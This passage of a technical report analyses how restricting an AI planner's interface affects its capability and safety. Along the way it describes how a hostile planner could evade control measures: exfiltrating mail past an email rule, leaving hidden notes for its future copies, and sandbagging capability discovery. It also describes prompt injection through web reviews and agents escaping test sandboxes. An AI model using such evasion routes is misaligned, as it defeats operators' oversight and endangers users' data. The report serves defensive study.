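All four systems assume a cooperative planner. Costa and colleagues trust the model, Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures (where the model itself has the wrong aims), and Twin Agent relies on the Safe Agent to refuse bad advice. Yu and colleagues allow the planner to be curious but only asked their four planners to make plans. None of the experiments gave a planner a reason to get around its interface.

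The email rule in the FIDES tests assumes that the planner is trusted. It lets a message go to someone who isn't cleared to read it, provided that no untrusted data influenced the planner's choice, because a trusted planner is then presumed to be doing what the user wants. A hostile planner could fetch the user's mailbox as the variable #emails and send it to an accomplice without reading it, and the rule would allow the message.

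SPA would be stricter about that message because its secrecy rule has no such exception. But its planner writes a short note on the purpose and meaning of each stored result, and later planners read those notes. SPA treats the notes as safe because no untrusted data went into them. A hostile planner could still use them to leave messages for the next day's copy of itself, much as the warehouse planner could by emptying a zone at night.

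A hostile planner behind PlanTwin could choose its audits and comparisons to identify a particular file, as the warehouse planner chose its sweeps to find the crate. The attacker in the matching experiment had no part in choosing the descriptions, so the experiment probably understates what a hostile planner could learn if the budget let it keep making requests.

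## Tests of how the interface changes what a planner can do

FIDES's security rules stopped o1 from completing more than a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. To measure the effect of a restriction, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only what it can see or do. Experiments of this kind show that some restrictions weaken a planner and others strengthen it.

### AlphaStar's camera and action limit

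StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and command hundreds of units in real time. The AI company DeepMind built a program called AlphaStar to play it, and restricted the program to make its matches against people fair. Earlier programs had issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, which no person could do. Choi (2020), who helped design the interface, explains in the thesis *AlphaStar* that such differences change what a game tests. For example, chess with a limit of one microsecond per move mostly tests how efficient the program's code is.

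*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes two main restrictions on AlphaStar. The first was a camera that, like a human player's, showed one part of the map in detail and took an action to move. Outside the camera's view, AlphaStar received little information about an enemy unit beyond its owner and position, and it couldn't place buildings. The second was a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds.

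One test of the camera restriction, which reduces what the program can see, compared versions of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human games. Against a strong opponent built into the game, the version without the restriction won 96% of the time and the version with it won 87%. The restriction therefore roughly tripled the share of games the program failed to win, from 4% to 13%.

The action limit had a less predictable effect. This table gives playing strength on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the built-in opponent scores 603:

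| Action limit, as a share of AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

At a tenth of the normal limit, or about 26 actions a minute, AlphaStar was much weaker but still far better than the built-in opponent. Loosening the limit also made it weaker, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a program allowed to act faster spends more of its training on controlling individual units and less on learning varied strategies. They ran these tests on one map with shortened training, so longer training might have removed the disadvantage of the looser limit.

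AlphaStar's interface still allowed about 10²⁶ choices at each step, or 86 bits, so 22 actions every five seconds could carry up to about 22,800 bits a minute, nearly 3,000 times the warehouse planner's 7.91 bits a minute. With all its restrictions, AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players, so restrictions that seem strict to a human player may still leave a program very capable.

### Simpler commands for a programming agent

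Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, made a planner stronger by simplifying its interface. They asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to fix 300 real faults in published software. It fixed 11.0% of them using the Linux shell, where programmers type commands that may have dozens of options each. It fixed 18.0% when it also had a small set of commands designed for language models.

The new commands searched for files, opened them and replaced numbered lines. The model saw at most 100 lines of a file at once, and a search that found more than 50 matches returned a request to be more specific. If an edit contained a syntax error, the software discarded it and showed the model what was wrong.

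Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 12.7%. Showing the model every earlier output instead of the last five reduced it to 15.0%. The success rate was 15.7% with no special search commands, but only 12.0% with a search tool that showed one result at a time. The model tended to call "next" until it had looked at every result, which could use up its budget of $4 per task.

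The model could still scroll through the rest of a file and use ordinary Linux commands. The simpler interface didn't shrink the reachable set, so it didn't make the planner safer the way deleting commands can.

### Why both results can be true

Let V*(I) be the score that the best possible planner could get through interface I, and let g(I) be how far the actual planner falls short of it. Then:

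score = V*(I) − g(I)

An ideal planner can ignore information and commands it doesn't need, so removing them can never raise V*. This assumes that thinking uses no resources and that nobody else behaves differently because the planner has fewer options. An actual planner has limited time, memory and training, which it may waste on extra options. Removing options can therefore reduce g by more than it reduces V*.

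For example, suppose the warehouse planner has to drive the forklift using five controls, and a delivery takes 20 steps. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. With the coarse command list, the planner only has to pick the right one of 241 commands. The list rules out many things the forklift could do, but it makes a planner that searches badly much more likely to complete the delivery.

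AlphaStar's camera interface probably lowered V*, the best performance the interface allows, without an equal reduction in g, the planner's shortfall from V*. SWE-agent's commands left V* about the same and reduced g. Loosening AlphaStar's action limit couldn't lower V*, so the drop in performance must have come from a larger g.

Coarse commands can also make harm easier. A weak planner might never find the 20 steps that put a pallet of solvent beside a heater, but it could put the pallet there by accident with a single "move" command. A designer who distrusts the planner has to check that V* is low for harmful goals, because a low score may only mean that g is high.

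### Newer models and wider interfaces

If better models have a smaller g, simplifying their interface should help them less. The project page for *mini swe agent*, a later program from the team behind SWE-agent, supports this. The program has only the shell and no special tools, yet it scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that people have checked. Its developers say many of the special tools are unnecessary now that models are more capable. The score isn't directly comparable with the 18.0% from 2024 because the tasks are different.

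Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested two newer models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on office work. One set of 174 tasks, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company. The other, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. They compared a shell with a fixed list of tools, such as 60 for the simulated company. They also tested a version in which the model wrote programs that could use only the listed tools, so that it could repeat or combine them in one step. The scores below, in percent, give credit for partly finished tasks:

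| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs using only listed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell and listed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell alone | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The restricted planners did much worse in the simulated company and somewhat worse at professional analysis. Restricting Opus 4.8 to the listed tools also more than tripled the text it processed per task in the simulated company. Giving a model both the shell and the tools didn't detectably improve its score over the shell alone.

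This loss has at least two possible causes. A shell can run any program, so its V* may be higher, and developers train models heavily on shell commands, so g may be lower. The inability to combine steps explains little of the loss, since allowing programs raised only one of the four scores. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where operators can safely isolate whatever it runs, and programs that can call only listed tools where security rules require a fixed list. For operators who need the fixed list, the loss of roughly 15 to 25 points in the simulated company is serious.

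To isolate the effect of how operations are presented, researchers have to keep the operations themselves the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) does this by comparing command lines with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering a model named tools with set inputs. Changing only the presentation substantially changed how the agents behaved and how much they cost to run.

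Such comparisons also depend on the agent using the interface it was assigned. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents given Model Context Protocol tools used only those tools in just six of 21 runs. This makes the comparison harder to interpret. It is a more serious problem for safety, because a list of tools does not restrict a planner that can also use a command line.

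### Screens, high-level commands and robots

Some agents operate software as a person would, by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. Others call named commands such as "create event". Named commands are coarser than clicks and keystrokes, but comparisons of the two approaches have given mixed results on which works better.

In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents completed 70.65% of tasks using only the screen, 53.23% using only commands, and 75.12% using both. But adding commands reduced success on tasks that took five to ten steps on the screen. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), by contrast, every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks. However, the researchers chose tasks that suit a command line, and the two kinds of agent used different models.

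Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, made a fairer comparison by giving the same model the same operations through a screen or through text commands. The tasks involved finding a way through buildings and picking out objects in 3D scans and videos:

| Task | Text commands | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Navigating with a guide to talk to | 67.4 | 63.4 |
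| Selecting parts of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Tracking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differ by at most four points, so neither style is clearly stronger when both offer the same operations. Named commands can also be dangerous because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, they can give an agent high-impact operations with precise settings.

In the task with a guide, the model acts like a robot's planner that chooses from a fixed set of skills. It picks a numbered exit, and the software moves it to the next viewpoint. However, the scenes were simulated or recorded, and both interfaces offered the same moves, so the comparison doesn't show what a robot's planner would lose by having only fixed skills.

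Researchers could test the effect of the interface by having one model control the same robot twice, first through skills such as "open the drawer" and then through direct control of the motors. The model would fail with the fixed skills if a job needed a movement nobody had programmed, such as freeing a drawer that sticks. Direct control would require it to work out every movement itself.

Another experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck suggests that models are getting better at this. They trained a general vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. It wrote the arm movements directly as text and succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 59% for a model designed for robots. If this also works on physical robots, engineers may be tempted to remove the execution layer, along with any safety rules it enforces.

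### The same games with a better memory

A planner's memory can matter as much as what it sees. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A test harness is the software that passes information and commands between the model and the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

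ARC Prize, which runs the test, says its Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game. Under this harness, the model must choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. The higher score therefore comes from better handling of what the model has already seen and thought, not from better percepts of the game.

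The two headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. At the "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other harness. At the "low" setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high scores for its model, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this result.

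Restarting a planner or limiting its memory is therefore a real restriction, at least on current models. But it doesn't shrink the reachable set, because the same moves remain available, and it weakens as models get better at writing notes to themselves. Astra wrote unusually compact notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make next.

Limits on the number of commands can also restrict a planner less than intended. With the Provider Adapter harness at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A limit set at the number of commands a person would need may therefore allow Astra about twice as many as it needs.

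### Commands and capabilities

People need more than a planner's command list to learn what it can do. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) describes a way to find out by giving an agent tasks and watching the results. The paper distinguishes actions, the individual choices an agent has, from capabilities, the results it can bring about by planning a series of actions.

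The main example is a game in which a character called Link has to defeat a monster called Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent has five possible actions, each a keystroke. None of them is "defeat Ganon", but an agent that plans well enough can defeat him with a sequence of keystrokes. A better planning algorithm can therefore give the agent new capabilities without giving it new actions.

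The method needs a simulator and a vocabulary of facts that users understand, such as "Ganon is alive" or "Link is next to the door". It has four steps:

1. Give the agent random starting points and goals, and record every state it passes through.
2. Translate each state into the users' vocabulary and ignore changes that the vocabulary can't express. Each remaining change is a possible capability, and the facts that changed are its effects.
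3. Replace particular objects with general terms, so that similar changes in different places count as one capability.
4. Find out when each capability works by testing competing explanations.

In the fourth step, for example, the software may not have determined whether Link must be next to Ganon to defeat him, must not be next to him, or can do it either way. It finds a sequence of states that the agent could complete under one of these possibilities but not under another, and has the agent try to move through them. The result rules out at least one possibility. The software repeats this for each fact and each capability, testing effects as well as conditions. It might then report that when Link is next to a living Ganon, the agent can reach a state where Ganon is dead.

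Verma and colleagues assume that each action always has the same result and that the agent sees the full state. These assumptions exclude most restricted planners. In their user studies, people found the resulting descriptions easier to understand and reason with than the keystrokes.

For the warehouse, such a list might include "block the fire exit", even though the planner can only move a pallet or wait. But the software could report this only if somebody had put fire exits in the vocabulary. It could also miss a capability that never appeared while the agent pursued its random goals. An agent that deliberately failed some of its tasks would appear less capable than it was, so the method is better suited to an honest planner than to one that may be hiding its abilities.

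### What a test score can't show

A score under one interface is a lower bound on what a better planner could do through the same interface. If p is the planner in the test:

score of p ≤ V*(I)

The test gives only a lower bound on V*. On the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, OpenAI reports scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra later reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness. Astra's result shows that the harness's memory limits don't make the games almost impossible to win, even though someone who had tested only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that they do.

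The same applies to harmful goals. If a planner fails to cause a particular accident in 300 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 1%. But this figure doesn't apply to a newer model, or to the same model with a better memory. The tester should therefore give the planner the best support that an operator or attacker could provide, including any harness its developer recommends.

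Only a proof can establish an upper limit on what every planner can do. One example is the reachable-set calculation showing that the forklift could not get to the fire exit in zone 6. Tests can still check the assumptions behind such a proof. If the forklift turns up in zone 6 during a test, the engineer's model of the warehouse is wrong.

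## What deployed systems show

One well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that a design can't fail in a certain way, and a good investigation can show how the failure happened. But we can learn very little from a single accident about how often such failures happen.

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, reported to a California regulator that an accident in October 2023 was its cars' first pedestrian injury in over five million miles (Cruise, 2024). If such injuries happen at random and at a steady rate, a first injury after five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from about one per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million. People also investigate only failures that do serious damage, so nobody knows how often the same design worked or failed harmlessly.

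That accident and an earlier one in Tempe, Arizona, both involved simplified percepts and coarse commands. The engineers used these to make the cars easier to build and test, not to contain the planners. Because neither planner was hostile, the accidents are evidence of how an interface can mislead a planner or misapply its commands, but not of whether an interface can contain a hostile planner.

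### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

The car's perception software turned readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each labelled as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's previously detected positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually follows the lane. The car steered and braked to avoid the predicted paths.

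But when an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It also gave "other" objects no goal and assumed they were standing still. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and then kept changing its mind:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
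| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Together, her positions showed that she was crossing the road, but the software never connected them because it treated her as a new object each time it changed her label. Whenever it kept a label long enough to assign her a direction, it assumed that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian. That label might have helped, although the software didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could infer a crossing only from their movement, and only if it kept the label.

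The abstraction map discarded information that the sensors had collected and the planner needed. No planner could have recovered her path from the latest list of objects alone, though one that kept its own record of earlier lists might have. The treatment of "other" objects also broke the basic condition for a faithful abstraction, that the model must allow every outcome that can really happen. An unidentified object might do almost anything, but the model allowed only for it to stay where it was.

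Uber had also restricted what the software could do in an emergency, meaning a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than a set limit. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In Tempe, the car travelled about 60 feet during that second, and the operator received no alert until the end of it. By then the software calculated that the hardest braking it was allowed to use couldn't prevent a collision, so its design called for a gradual slowdown. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

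Limiting a planner's commands makes a system safer only if doing less is safer. A forklift that waits is usually harmless, but a car that keeps going at 40 mph isn't. The designer of a restricted planner therefore has to check what happens when the execution layer rejects or delays a command, as well as when it carries the command out.

The interface was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

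Uber's engineers later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's safety systems on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

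Uber then ran a simulation of the accident with software from September 2018. The new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. This is good evidence that better software could have avoided this accident. But the engineers had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the simulation how much keeping the earlier positions helped. The engineers also knew in advance which accident the software would face.

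### San Francisco, October 2023

Most of the evidence about the San Francisco accident comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which redacted parts of Exponent's report before publication. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, drew harsher conclusions from the same two reports.

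A Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The software estimated the severity of a collision to choose its response. The published parts of Exponent's report name two of the inputs to that estimate: whether the other party was a motor vehicle or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, and whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. These two inputs have only eight possible combinations, or 3 bits.

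The software worked out where the impact was from the nearby objects it had tracked just beforehand. The lidar sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. It therefore chose an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it drove on.

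The software had also lost and regained the label "pedestrian" for the woman several times. This didn't affect its choice of response, because it treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a person. Merging "pedestrian" with "unknown object" therefore avoided the trouble that changing labels had caused in Tempe. Merging percepts is safe when the response to the merged group suits its most vulnerable member. The software had no such cautious default for distinguishing a front impact from a side impact, though a designer could have required an emergency stop whenever the point of impact was uncertain.

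"Outermost lane stop" is a coarse command because it specifies a result and leaves the driving to other software. Getting out of traffic is sensible after a minor bump or a breakdown. Engineers call the intended end state a minimal risk condition, but Koopman notes that this only means a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. In San Francisco the command was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software had no reliable way to detect whether anyone was. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

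The car stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement, making one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software classified this as a loss of control over the car's motion. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A basic wheel check unrelated to detecting people therefore reduced the harm after the more sophisticated software had wrongly assessed the situation.

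Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission before moving again. The lunar rover's scheme puts a similar check before any irreversible step. A stationary car would have blocked traffic and other drivers could have run into it, but in this case moving was far worse.

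Before the collision, the planning software also didn't consider that the Nissan might hit the woman and throw her into the Cruise car's lane. It considered only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. Yet 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths the software predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided the woman it hit. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman replies that the car could physically have stopped in time, and that the industry advertises reactions faster than a person's.

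Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The programs worked as written, but the design relied on assumptions that didn't hold. Testing each component against its specification wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the specification allowed the car to move off without checking underneath.

Cruise said in a public statement that it had updated the software "to address the underlying issues" and recalled the earlier version in November 2023. It also paused all its driving operations and created the post of chief safety officer. Cruise didn't explain in the statement how the new software responds to a collision, so an outsider can't tell whether it fixed this particular mistake or the broader problem of moving a car that may have somebody under it.

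### Which websites an agent can use

Some current products restrict their planners. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes the protections for an agent that browses the web for a user. The agent's planner reads web pages, so anyone who can put text on a page can try a prompt injection.

For each task, Google's design sorts websites into those the agent may only read and those it may also act on, for example by clicking or typing. The planner can propose new sites, but separate software that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides whether they are relevant to the task.

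Suppose a user is logged in to 20 sites and asks the agent to compare the price of a kettle at three shops and add one to her basket at a particular shop. Without restrictions, the agent could carry data from any of the 20 sites to any other, which gives 20 × 19 = 380 routes. If it may read only the three shops and act only on the one with the basket, two routes remain, one from each of the other shops to that one. Because the agent has no access to her email, a hostile review at one of the shops can't make the agent read it.

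The restriction is less useful within a single site. The shop's buttons and customer reviews are on the same website, so an agent allowed to act there can click any button that a hostile review might tell it to click. An attacker might also collect data from a site where the agent is allowed to type, if what it types appears in public.

Chrome's second protection is a separate model that checks each action the planner proposes. The checker receives a description of the action but not the web page, and it rejects actions that don't serve the user's stated goal. This borrows from the dual-model pattern, except that here the planner is the model that reads the hostile text. If a review causes the planner to propose buying a gift card when the user asked it to find a kettle, the checker can reject the purchase.

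Hiding the page from the checker protects the checker from direct attack but also limits what it can detect. If an invoice carries a thief's account number, the description the checker receives may look exactly like the payment the user wanted. In Google's design, the user is also asked to approve certain actions, such as purchases and payments, but she may not know the right account number.

These are claims about a design, and measuring how well it works requires separate tests. Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Argon measures the model's own resistance to attacks, not the effect of Chrome's restrictions. To measure that effect, a tester would have to run the same attacks on the browser with and without each protection, and count the useful tasks completed, as Costa and colleagues did for FIDES. The attackers should also know how the protections work, because real attackers could read about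 them in Google's post.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a rule for deciding which agents may work without supervision. Within a single session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes input that an outsider could have tampered with.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

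If a job requires all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them.

An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's private mail and sends replies has all three properties. A hostile message could make the assistant find a password and send it to the attacker. The operator could block this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by denying it access to the private mail, or by asking the user to approve each reply.

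The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require anyone to predict whether a model will fall for an attack. But it only counts properties, so reading one yes-or-no answer from an outsider counts the same as reading the whole web, which gives an attacker far more to work with. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. A warehouse planner that reads suppliers' notes and moves pallets by forklift could put solvent beside a heater without access to any private data. The rule would cover this case if the operator classed the forklift as a sensitive system, but the operator would then have to decide what counts as sensitive.

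An attacker can also get around the rule by spreading an attack over more than one session. An assistant might read a stranger's message on Monday and save a note about it, then use the note on Tuesday while handling private mail. Each session seems to meet the rule unless the operator treats the saved note as untrusted input.

The rule addresses prompt injection but doesn't protect against a planner that is itself hostile. It allows an agent with no untrusted input to read private data and send messages unsupervised, so a hostile planner could leak the data. An operator who distrusts the planner needs a different rule, such as requiring approval for every message.

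### How safety cases word a limit

To rely on restrictions like these, a developer has to state exactly what they prevent and show that they work, for example in a safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 papers on the subject and distinguished three types of claim. One type, which they call constraint-based, relies on a limit placed on the system, such as what it can do (actuation), what data and systems it can reach (access), or what form its input and output can take (modality).

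These limits call for different evidence. For the warehouse planner, they might look like this:

| Limit | Possible wording | Evidence needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation | "The planner can only wait or move a pallet between zones" | Proof that the execution layer refuses everything else, and a reachable set with no harmful states | The model behind the proof leaves out a puddle or a person |
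| Access | "The planner can't reach customer records or any outside network" | A list of every file, account and connection available to it, and attempts by testers to get past them | The planner infers the secret, or persuades somebody to look it up |
| Modality | "The planner receives one of 48 percepts and never any text or images" | Software that rejects every other message, and a check that nothing else gets through | A permitted percept is false, or its timing carries information |

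A claim that a planner's access is "limited" or "restricted" is too vague to test. "The planner has limited access to the forklift" could mean that it controls only the brakes or that it works only on weekdays. A usable claim also states its conditions. Lee and colleagues recommend specifying the context, the boundaries of control and the assumptions about the system's capabilities. For the forklift, the conditions would include dry floors, a working braking sensor and no other network connection to the planner.

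In 2026, agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached outside systems from test environments that were meant to be closed. A developer can cause this kind of failure just by leaving a connection open, even if clever agents don't generally widen their interfaces. A configuration file that lists the permitted connections is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can access, and testers also have to look for connections that aren't on the list.

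The two car accidents show how a developer can choose the wrong claim. Uber's engineers could have truthfully claimed that their software never braked harder than a set limit, and Cruise's that its car pulled over after a minor collision. Evidence for either claim would have shown that the software worked as designed, but not that the design was safe. Cruise needed to show that its car would never move while somebody was underneath it, which would have required tests with dummies under the car, including some hidden from its lidar.

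A safety case also needs updating when the system changes. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on language models that others maintain and may change without notice. After such a change, a test showing that the planner refuses bad instructions may no longer apply. A proof that the execution layer blocks forbidden commands still applies if it covers every possible planner, as the lunar rover's proof does. But if the operator gives the warehouse planner an email account, the claim that it can only wait or move pallets is no longer true.
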